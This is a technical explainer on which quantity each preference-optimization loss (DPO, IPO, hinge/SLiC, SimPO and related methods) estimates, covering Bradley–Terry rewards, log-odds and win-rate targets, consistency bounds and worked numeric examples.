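# What Human Preference Does Each Preference-Optimization Loss Estimate?

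## What does it mean for a preference loss to estimate something?

Preference optimization is a way of training language models on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one on a calibrated scale. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first trains a separate scoring model. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

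DPO trains a model by minimizing a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model fits annotators' choices. IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO use other formulas. The recorded choices are a sample from a much larger population of possible annotators and response pairs. The model that minimizes the loss is an estimate of some fact about that population, and the formula determines which one.

### Comparisons and rewards

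A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This makes it a *policy*, written π(y|x). Training starts from a fixed *reference model*, π_ref, which is usually the model after training on example answers. The compared responses come from a *sampling distribution*, μ. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, μ is the reference model, but practitioners often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. The annotator can be a human or a language model. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for these methods now contain judgments from a strong language model.

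Annotators disagree, so a preference is a probability, η, that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first of two responses. η can be far from 0 or 1. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two trained models, the judges agreed with one another 65% of the time. If every pair were equally contested and the judges chose independently, η would be about 0.77, since 0.77² + 0.23² is roughly 0.65.

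The *Bradley–Terry model* ties these probabilities to a hidden score. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x,y) and that

η = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, then η = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Inverting this relation shows that the *log-odds*, log(η/(1−η)), equal the reward difference.

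This assumption is stronger than it looks. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778, because reward differences add and so odds multiply: 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.778. Real annotators could still choose A over C nine times in ten. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) identifies two approximations on which RLHF relies. The first is that pointwise rewards can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to collected data will remain accurate on the new responses that the policy produces. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model,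 but its derivation still assumes that a reward exists.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. Without that pull, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

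The objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r in the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r) for each prompt. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_r. So the optimal policy is proportional to the reference model times exp(reward/β).

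A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e², about 7.4, which raises A's share to 65%. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only 2.7, which raises A's share to 40%, so the optimal policy still produces the worse response more often than the better one. Finding the difference in reward therefore requires comparing the policy's odds with the reference model's, because the policy's own probabilities are not enough.

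In practice nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. The trick in DPO is that nobody has to. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. Write h for the gap between the two responses in log(policy/reference):

h = log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

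Then for the optimal policy r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = βh, and so η = σ(βh). The policy now predicts the annotators' choices with no reward model in between. Fitting those predictions by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, gives the DPO loss. It is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(βh),

with the chosen response in first place and the rejected one in second. Lambert warns that it is easy to take this for training a policy directly and to overlook that DPO is still fitting a reward. That *implicit reward* is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

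The cancellation loses information about the level of the reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the preference probabilities, because they depend only on reward differences. It does not change the optimal policy either, because Z(x) absorbs the extra factor. Comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and they cannot distinguish a pair of excellent answers from a pair of poor ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all the rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the example with β = 0.5, the rewards 2 and 1 become implicit rewards of 0.59 and −0.41, which keeps the gap of 1. The requirement that probabilities sum to one sets the level, so comparing implicit rewards across prompts does not show which prompt received the better answer.

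### Targets and consistency

An *estimator* is a procedure that turns a sample into an estimate. Its *target*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the quantity the estimate converges to as the sample grows. The choice of loss decides the target, so even on simple data two losses can give different estimates without either being wrong. For the five ratings 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, the total squared distance is smallest from the mean, 2, while the total absolute distance is smallest from the median, 0.

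Preference losses behave in the same way. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first response of a pair. With unlimited data, the average DPO loss on that pair is

0.6 · log(1 + e^(−βh)) + 0.4 · log(1 + e^(βh)),

and this is smallest when βh = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general statement: if the fitted gap may be any function of the prompt and the pair, the DPO loss is smallest when the gap equals the log-odds of η everywhere. A different curve in place of the logarithm can put the minimum somewhere else for the very same 60–40 split. Note also that β plays no part in the target for βh. It only converts that target into a movement of the policy, so halving β doubles h.

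An estimator is *consistent* for a quantity when it converges to that quantity. A loss can be consistent for one quantity and not for another. Suppose a loss's minimizer had βh = 1 whenever a majority preferred the first response and βh = −1 whenever a majority preferred the second. The loss would be consistent for the majority's choice, but it couldn't be used to measure how large the majority was.

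DPO is also consistent for the majority's choice, again if the fitted gap is unrestricted, because log-odds are positive exactly when η exceeds one half. Wills and colleagues bound how far accuracy, the share of annotators' judgments that the sign of h predicts correctly, can fall below the best possible. The shortfall is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest attainable. This bound is loose. An excess loss of 0.02 is small compared with the loss of about 0.69 for a model that is indifferent between all responses, but it still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

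### What there is to recover

In the earlier example, response A is preferred to response B with probability 0.6, B to response C with probability 0.7, and A to C with probability 0.778. A loss could recover at most the reward differences, which are 0.41 between A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and their sum, 1.25, between A and C. These differences measure how much better one response is than another on an additive scale.

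Preference probabilities require fewer assumptions than rewards do, because they exist whether or not any reward does. If annotators chose A over C 90% of the time, all three probabilities would be well defined, but no assignment of rewards would reproduce them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) takes the preference probability as the basic object because the comparisons determine it however the labels came about.

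A full ranking keeps only the order A, B, C, which would be the same whether every probability were 0.51 or 0.99. Majority verdicts on each pair taken separately are weaker still, because they need not form an order. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Without cycles or ties, the verdicts carry the same information as the ranking. The single best response carries the least information. It is enough for a system that always returns one answer, but it does not give the order of B and C.

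A developer optimizing the KL-regularized objective needs more than a ranking of responses. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β), so the sizes of the reward differences determine how much probability should move. A loss that recovers only the order of the rewards can shift probability in the right direction for every pair but by the wrong amount.

### Average win rate

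Another candidate, the *average win rate* of a response, does not fit neatly on this scale. It is the probability that the response beats another response drawn from μ, that is, the average of η over opponents. It is also called the normalized Borda score, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward also has a higher average win rate, whatever μ is, but reward and average win rate are not interchangeable.

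The win rate depends on the opponent. A response with reward 1 wins 73% of comparisons against a response with reward 0, but 50% against another response with reward 1. The win rate also flattens out at the top, so more reward barely raises the win rate of a response that already wins 98% of the time. As a result, win rate and average reward can rank two policies differently. If the opponent always has reward 0, a steady policy that always produces responses with reward 1 has an average reward of 1 and wins 73% of the time. An erratic policy that produces responses with reward 4 half the time and reward −1 the other half has a higher average reward, 1.5, but wins only 63% of the time (98% when its reward is 4 and 27% when it is −1).

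Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation of a policy that preference data alone can support. They require the evaluation to rise with η when the prompt and both responses are fixed, and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. The second requirement rules out the common practice of scoring a model by how well it orders the pairs in a fixed dataset, because the model may hardly ever produce those responses.

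However, the theorem does not settle the choice between the two policies above, because it permits any increasing function of η inside the average. Averaging η itself gives the ordinary win rate. Averaging the log-odds of η gives, under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward minus a constant. Both satisfy the conditions, but they differ in how much a large improvement counts compared with a small one. That weighting is the developer's decision, and developers may make it without noticing when they choose a loss.

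### Four ways to miss

A developer who wants the reward differences behind the annotators' choices may get a trained model whose values of βh do not match them. This mismatch has four possible causes, which need different remedies.

If the loss estimates something other than the intended preference, more data and a larger model only bring the estimate closer to the wrong quantity. The remedy is to use a different loss or interpret the result differently.

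When no reward fits the preference probabilities, Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting a Bradley–Terry model leads to the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs that the dataset compares. They also ran a synthetic experiment to separate the error caused by this mismatch from the error caused by limited data. One set of preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. They altered the other so that no reward could fit it, while keeping the closest reward the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached that common reward in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. Part of the remaining error on the second set would persist with any amount of data.

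The model may also be unable to represent the target. Classical consistency theorems assume that the fitted function can take any shape, which no neural network of fixed size can do. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers two responses so alike that every setting of the model gives them nearly the same score. A model that orders them correctly then has nearly the same loss as one that orders them wrongly, so bringing the loss close to its minimum does not ensure the correct order. The proof uses a worst case in which all of the data falls on one such pair. It therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but it does not show that DPO usually misorders responses that are clearly different.

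Finally, the data or the training may be insufficient. The number of comparisons matters, and so does which responses they connect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine the gap between A and C. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, the difference between the groups remains undetermined no matter how many labels each group has, unless the model's structure determines it. Pukdee and colleagues defined a measure of this connectivity and computed it for reward models they trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. On a common test set drawn from one of the four, UltraFeedback, the model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy and the one trained on SHP reached 78%. Two datasets that emphasize safety gave 74% and 75%, with larger reward gaps than SHP but far lower connectivity to the test set. The result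 is suggestive at best, because it covers only four datasets and the safety data also differ from the test set in subject.

Wills and colleagues combine several of these errors in a single bound for DPO. The excess loss is at most the sum of terms for limited model capacity, preferences that fit no reward, the finite sample and incomplete optimization. The bound cannot include a term for a mistaken target, because excess loss measures the distance to the minimum of the loss that the developer chose. A model can therefore bring its excess loss to zero while converging on a quantity that nobody wanted.

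## What do DPO, IPO and hinge losses converge to?

For a single pair of responses, the average of a preference loss over all annotators depends only on the preference probability η and the policy's gap h, so we can use calculus to find the loss's target, the h that minimizes this average. DPO, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and the hinge loss behind SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) have three different targets, and they remain different even with more data.

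### One pair at a time

Write ℓ(h) for the loss when an annotator chooses the first response. When the annotator chooses the second, the gap between the chosen and the rejected response changes sign, so the loss is ℓ(−h). The average loss on the pair is

η · ℓ(h) + (1 − η) · ℓ(−h).

For DPO, ℓ(h) = −log σ(βh), and the derivative of the average with respect to h simplifies to

β · (σ(βh) − η).

This is negative while the policy's prediction, σ(βh), is below η and positive once it is above, so the minimum is where the two are equal. Solving for h gives the log-odds target again:

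h = log(η/(1 − η)) / β.

IPO uses a square in place of the logarithm: ℓ(h) = (h − 1/(2β))². A vote for the first response pulls h toward 1/(2β), and a vote for the second pulls it toward −1/(2β). The derivative of the average is 2h − (2η − 1)/β, which is zero at

h = (η − ½) / β.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), falls linearly until the chosen response leads by 1/β and is zero from there on. Between h = −1/β and h = 1/β, the average loss on the pair is 1 − (2η − 1)βh, which decreases as h grows if η is above one half. Beyond h = 1/β, votes for the first response no longer reduce the loss, while votes for the second keep increasing it. The minimum is therefore at h = 1/β whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the first response. If a majority prefers the second response, the minimum is at h = −1/β, and at an exact tie every value from −1/β to 1/β minimizes the loss.

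The table gives the target for βh in each case. The fourth column shows IPO again with its own β set to a quarter of DPO's, but h is still multiplied by DPO's β.

| η | DPO | IPO | IPO, quarter β | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1 |

At the same β, IPO moves the policy much less than DPO does, but much of that difference arises because β has a different scale in each loss. Near η = ½ the log-odds are about 4(η − ½), so dividing IPO's β by four makes the two targets nearly equal for weak preferences. They still differ for strong ones. When η rises from 0.9 to 0.99, DPO's target more than doubles, while IPO's grows by less than a quarter.

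The hinge column simplifies what SLiC does. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities, without subtracting the reference model's. It also adds a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to a target text, such as a reference summary. This term restores some of the information about how strong the preference is. Suppose that only two responses exist, that each is the target text half the time, and that the margin and both weights equal 1. The best policy then produces the first response with probability 0.5 + (2η − 1), up to a ceiling of 0.73, where its log-probability exceeds the other response's by the full margin. A 55% preference gives 0.60 and a 60% preference gives 0.70, but any preference above about 62% gives 0.73.

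A hinge margin on raw log-probabilities also makes the policy itself favour the majority's choice, whereas DPO and IPO set only how much the log-probability gap between the two responses changes from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that response.

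SLiC produced good results in summarization even though its training discarded the strength of preferences. Zhao and colleagues found that human judges preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC model to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%, although the two models performed similarly when summary length was equal. A separate ranking model had labelled each of the SLiC model's training pairs with a single verdict, so most information about strength was lost before the hinge loss was applied.

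### One score per response

A policy cannot choose its gap for each pair separately. Each response y has a single score, s(y) = log(π/π_ref), and every gap is a difference between two scores, h = s(y₁) − s(y₂). The gap between A and C must therefore equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Wills and colleagues prove the converse, that if the gaps around every cycle of three responses sum to zero, some set of scores produces them.

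In the earlier example with three responses, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and A to C with probability 0.778. These preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO's targets for βh are reward differences, and the target for A over C is the sum of the targets for A over B and B over C. A policy that can represent any distribution over responses therefore meets all three targets at once and recovers the reward differences. This holds however often the dataset compares each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

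IPO's targets for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.278. A policy could meet all three only if the third equaled the sum of the first two, 0.3, so IPO converges to a compromise even though a reward fits the annotators' preferences perfectly.

### IPO recovers the average win rate

To find the compromise, suppose that the two responses in each comparison come independently from the sampling distribution μ. Changing s(y) affects every comparison that includes y, and at the minimum these effects cancel. For each response y, this means that

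average of s(y) − s(y′) = average of (η(y,y′) − ½)/β,

where both averages run over opponents y′ from μ. The left side is s(y) minus a constant that is the same for every response. The right side is the average win rate of y, minus one half, divided by β. So s(y) equals the average win rate divided by β, plus a constant, and the policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(average win rate of y / β).

If the dataset draws A, B and C equally often, their average win rates are 0.626, 0.533 and 0.341, counting a response drawn against itself as half a win. The fitted values of βh are then 0.093, 0.193 and 0.285, each 0.007 away from its pairwise target.

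Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived this formula by maximizing a general objective, the average of Ψ(η) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. The average of Ψ(η) replaces the reward in the formula for the best policy. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is the policy that RLHF and DPO are designed to find.

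IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity function, Ψ(η) = η, which gives the method its name, because the log-odds have no upper limit. Raising η from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. At η = 1 the log-odds are infinite, and no value of β keeps the policy near the reference model. Average win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO never moves a gap by more than 1/β.

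Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the squared loss on individual votes has the same minimizer as the objective defined by win rates, so there is no need to estimate every response's win rate and then optimize a policy against it. They also proved that the minimizer is unique if μ and the reference model can produce the same responses. If μ never produces some response, the loss does not constrain that response's probability.

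Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses with higher rewards have higher average win rates, so IPO ranks responses correctly whatever μ is. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) extends this result to any preferences that strengthen along a ranking, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B or B is to C.

The spacing is another matter. Let A, B and C now have rewards of 4, 3 and 0, so that the second reward gap is three times the first. The gaps in average win rate depend on which responses the dataset contains:

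| Share of A, B, C in μ | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.16 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.07 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.7 |

When C dominates the dataset, A and B both win nearly all their comparisons, so their win rates are close. At β = 0.1, IPO doubles the odds of A against B relative to the reference model. When A and B dominate, it multiplies those odds by about eight. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for Bradley–Terry preferences in which a few good responses are well separated in quality from one another and from a long tail of poor ones. Under these conditions, shifting the sampling toward better responses always widens IPO's gaps among the good ones. A developer who uses IPO therefore sets part of the target by choosing whose responses to compare, whereas DPO's target doesn't depend on that choice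 under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Hinge margins around three responses

The hinge loss targets a lead of 1/β for every pair with a clear majority. But if A leads B by 1/β and B leads C by 1/β, A must lead C by 2/β. The loss therefore cannot meet all three targets for any three responses that a majority ranks in order, so its targets conflict even more often than IPO's do.

That compromise can fail to preserve the ranking. With the earlier preferences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778, and a dataset that compares the three pairs equally often, the average hinge loss is smallest when B leads C by 1/β and A is tied with B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Raising A's lead over B from 0 to 1/β would reduce the loss on that pair by 0.20, but it would increase the loss on A and C by 0.22, because A already leads C by 1/β. If the dataset compared A with B 20% more often than the other pairs, the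 reduction would be 0.24, which outweighs the increase, and A's lead over B would jump from 0 to 1/β.

So the hinge loss is consistent for the majority's choice when each pair is taken separately, but not for the ranking when each response has a single score. This holds even if the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In that case, DPO recovers both the ranking and the reward, and IPO recovers the ranking.

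The hinge loss has a similar weakness in the older problem of ranking items from individual good-or-bad labels. It gives the same score to every item that is more likely good than bad, so the scores can't be used to rank those items. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) proves that a low hinge loss on individual items gives no useful guarantee about the hinge loss on pairs, whereas the logistic and exponential losses do have such a guarantee.

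### A family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place all three methods in one family. Each loss has the form f(βh), where h is the chosen response's lead and f is a curve from the literature on classification, the problem of predicting a yes-or-no label. They list six curves, three of which had no counterpart in preference optimization at the time. The calculation for a single pair gives the target of each, for η strictly between 0 and 1:

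| Loss | f(u), where u = βh | Target for u |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | log-odds |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | log-odds |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | half the log-odds |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2η − 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 2η − 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 or −1 |

The squared loss here centres on 1, whereas IPO's formula would centre on ½, so β in this table corresponds to β/2 in IPO.

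The six curves give only three kinds of target. Switching from the logistic to the exponential loss has the same effect on the target as doubling β, while switching to the squared loss changes what the policy measures. The same holds for the reward behind the policy. Tang and colleagues prove that minimizing any of these losses directly over policies gives the same result as fitting a reward with that loss and then finding the best KL-regularized policy for it. That reward is the annotators' own if the loss is logistic and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the average win rate if the loss is squared, whatever the preferences are.

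They also tested whether the choice of curve matters in practice. They relabelled a summarization dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, then trained much smaller models on it with each of the six losses and a range of values for β. They used the same preference model to compare each trained model's summaries with those of a fixed, strong policy. Models trained with each loss reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The two squared losses did best with β around 1, and most of the others with β around 10.

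This is good evidence that a developer who tunes β and keeps the best checkpoint will see little difference in win rate, but much weaker evidence about the losses' targets. Performance rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, so the best checkpoints were not necessarily close to the minimum of their loss. A win rate against one opponent also cannot show whether the gaps between responses match differences in reward or differences in win rate.

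The smooth losses in the family can be expected to behave similarly early in training, because close to h = 0 each one looks like a parabola and so resembles IPO with a suitable β. Under this approximation, the exponential loss should need the same β as the squared loss, but in the experiment its KL divergence at large β was closer to that of the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues attribute such differences to the shape of the curves further from h = 0, where the squared loss rises once the gap passes its target, while the logistic and exponential losses keep falling.

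### Consistency for pairwise verdicts

For a single pair with no constraint from other pairs, all six losses at least identify the majority's choice. For the convex ones this follows from the slope at zero. The derivative of the average loss at h = 0 is (2η − 1) · β · f′(0). If f slopes downward at zero, this is negative whenever η exceeds one half, and the minimum of a convex curve must then lie on the positive side. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a classical theorem by Bartlett and colleagues that the condition is also necessary: a convex loss of this form identifies the majority exactly when f is differentiable at zero and slopes downward there. (The Savage loss levels off at both ends and so is not convex, but its target, the log-odds, has the right sign anyway.)

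In practice, a developer never reaches the minimum exactly. Wills and colleagues give a short, standard proof of their bound for DPO, by which the shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss:

1. Let q = σ(βh) be the policy's predicted probability. If q and η are on the same side of one half, the verdict is right and the shortfall is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the shortfall is 2|η − ½|. Since one half lies between η and q, this is at most 2|η − q|.
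2. The excess logistic loss on the pair is exactly the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability η and one that lands heads with probability q.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a general fact about KL divergence, states that |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. The shortfall on the pair is therefore at most √2 times the square root of its excess loss.
4. Averaging over pairs preserves the bound, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

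No proof could tighten this bound much. Suppose that every pair splits 60–40 and the policy always gives the majority's choice a probability just under 50%. Its excess loss is only about 0.02, but it ranks every pair wrongly, so its accuracy is 40% when 60% was possible.

The hinge loss has a stronger guarantee of this kind, because the shortfall in accuracy is never larger than the excess loss. An excess of 0.02 limits the shortfall to 2 percentage points, while DPO's bound allows 20. On a 60–40 pair, for example, the lowest average hinge loss is 0.8, and any policy that favours the wrong response averages at least 1. The excess is then at least 0.2, which is also the shortfall in accuracy. The hinge loss therefore suits someone who wants only the majority's verdict on unrelated pairs. The guarantee is much less useful when each response has a single score, because the excess may be unable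 to reach zero. In the example where A and B tie, it cannot fall below 0.067 per pair.

Mohri and Zhong obtain a bound without a square root for DPO too, by considering only models whose gap between any two responses is at least some margin γ. The shortfall relative to the best such model is then at most the excess loss divided by βγ. However, these models cannot represent near-indifference.

### Proper losses and models of human choice

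The logistic and Savage losses have different curves but the same target, because both apply a strictly *proper loss* to the same forecast. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if, when an event has probability η, no forecast has a lower expected loss than η. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. DPO turns the gap h into a forecast, σ(βh), and applies the logarithmic loss, while the Savage loss applies squared error to that forecast. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both strictly proper, so both methods lead to σ(βh) = η. Hinge training gives a gap of 1/β whatever the size of the majority, so that gap cannot serve as a forecast in this way.

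*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects proper losses to a broad class of models of human choice. In these models, each response has a utility, and the probability of choosing one response over another is an increasing function F of the difference in their utilities. Annotators may also decline to choose. The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which F is the logistic function and nobody abstains. The main theorem shows how to construct a strictly proper loss that links any such F to any loss, convex or not, that strictly falls as the chosen response's lead grows. The paper concludes that a developer can design a preference loss without committing to a particular model of human choice.

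This allows freedom in design, but the target still depends on how people choose. The average loss on a pair depends on η and on the curve f, and F enters only through η. Suppose annotators follow the normal CDF instead of the logistic one, and one response has a utility 1 higher than another. About 84% of them choose the higher-utility response, and DPO converges to βh = 1.67, the log-odds of 0.84, whichever proper loss the theorem supplies. Recovering the utility difference of 1 requires knowing F.

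There is also little evidence so far that non-convex losses work better in practice. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of a non-convex loss with the exponential loss on a small Gemma model. The non-convex versions won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs.

Their framework excludes IPO's squared loss because it rises again once the chosen response's lead passes 1/(2β). They point out that such upturns have long caused trouble in classification. In IPO, however, the upturn is part of the reason the scores converge to average win rates. With rewards of 4, 3 and 0 and equal sampling, the fitted βh between A and C is 0.55, which is already past 0.5, the point where votes for A start to reduce the gap. If the loss were flat beyond that point, those votes would no longer reduce the gap, and the scores would no longer equal the average win rates.

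## What do SimPO, ORPO and KTO converge to?

DPO and IPO compare two responses to the same prompt and measure the policy against a reference model. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) don't use a reference model, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) doesn't need paired responses. The papers that introduced these three methods justify them mainly with gradient analysis and benchmark results. They don't fully describe what each loss converges to, but the losses are simple enough that we can work it out.

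### SimPO inflates the log-odds

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by β times its average log-probability per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write |y| for the number of tokens and u for the gap between two scores:

u = β · log π(y₁|x)/|y₁| − β · log π(y₂|x)/|y₂|.

When the chosen response is first in the pair, the loss is −log σ(u − γ). Meng and colleagues added the margin γ, a positive constant, so that the chosen response's score would exceed the rejected one's by at least γ.

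They list a more rigorous theoretical analysis as future work. The one-pair calculation that gave DPO's target works here too. The average loss over annotators is

η · log(1 + e^(γ−u)) + (1 − η) · log(1 + e^(γ+u)),

and its derivative is zero when η · σ(γ − u) = (1 − η) · σ(γ + u). This is a quadratic equation in e^u, with the solution

e^u = [(2η − 1) + √((2η − 1)² + 4η(1 − η)e^(−2γ))] / (2(1 − η)e^(−γ)).

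When the margin γ is 0, the solution reduces to the log-odds. The table shows what the margin adds. Meng and colleagues used margins between 0.3 and 1.6 in their four main setups, and the last column is included only to show the trend.

| η | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.6 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 9.31 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 12.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.59 | 6.19 | 14.58 |

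The gap always favors the response the majority prefers, but it overstates the log-odds, by the largest factor when the preference is weak. Near an even split, the margin multiplies the log-odds by (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 1.86 at γ = 1. For near-unanimous preferences, it adds almost exactly γ. At γ = 10, a 99% preference produces a gap only 1.6 times that of a 60% preference, although its log-odds are 11 times as large. Raising γ therefore moves SimPO's target from one like DPO's toward the hinge loss's, which depends only on which response the majority prefers.

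SimPO's loss is logistic, but its margin γ keeps it from estimating the log-odds. Meng and colleagues present the margin as part of a Bradley–Terry model and compare it to home advantage, the allowance that sports statisticians make for the host team. But the host team is known before the match, whereas SimPO's formula handicaps whichever response has won. With equal scores and γ = 1, it gives each response a 27% chance of winning. These add up to 54% rather than 100%, so they are not a forecast of the vote, and the argument from proper losses does not apply.

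*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes SimPO's margin as a strong push that persists until the chosen response leads by at least γ/β in average log-probability, but the gradient from a single vote still has half its maximum weight at that lead and never reaches zero. The gap stops growing because of votes for the other response. At γ = 1, a pair settles at a lead larger than the margin only if more than about 64% of annotators prefer the same response.

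*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the margin also reduces the extra weight that misranked pairs receive during training. A pair with a gap of −2 gets 7.4 times as much weight as a pair with a gap of +2 under DPO, but 3.5 times as much under SimPO with γ = 1.

SimPO's pairwise targets do not add up, even for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. For the responses A, B and C with preferences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778, the targets at γ = 1 are 0.73 and 1.43 for the neighbouring pairs and 1.98 for A over C, which is less than their sum. As with IPO, the policy has to compromise. The order survives if the opponents in the dataset come independently from μ and the policy can give responses any scores. Suppose that A had the higher reward but not the higher score. Against every opponent, A would win more often than B and lead by no more, so the votes would pull A's score upward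 more strongly than B's. At the minimum the pulls on each response cancel, so A and B could not both be there. (The argument needs a smooth curve, so it does not cover the hinge loss.)

### Likelihood per token, with no baseline

Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model partly to save memory and partly because of a mismatch they saw in DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by implicit reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. DPO's target concerns the change from the reference model, so this mismatch does not show that DPO missed it. SimPO's target concerns the trained policy itself. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that ranking by reward then agrees with ranking by likelihood at generation time. With unlimited data and complete optimization, the starting model does not affect the scores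 of the compared responses.

SimPO ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, but a policy samples whole responses according to their total probability. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and a worse one has 20 tokens with an average of −1.2. SimPO ranks the first higher, but their total log-probabilities are −90 and −24, so the policy produces the second about e^66 times as often. The two rankings agree when responses are the same length.

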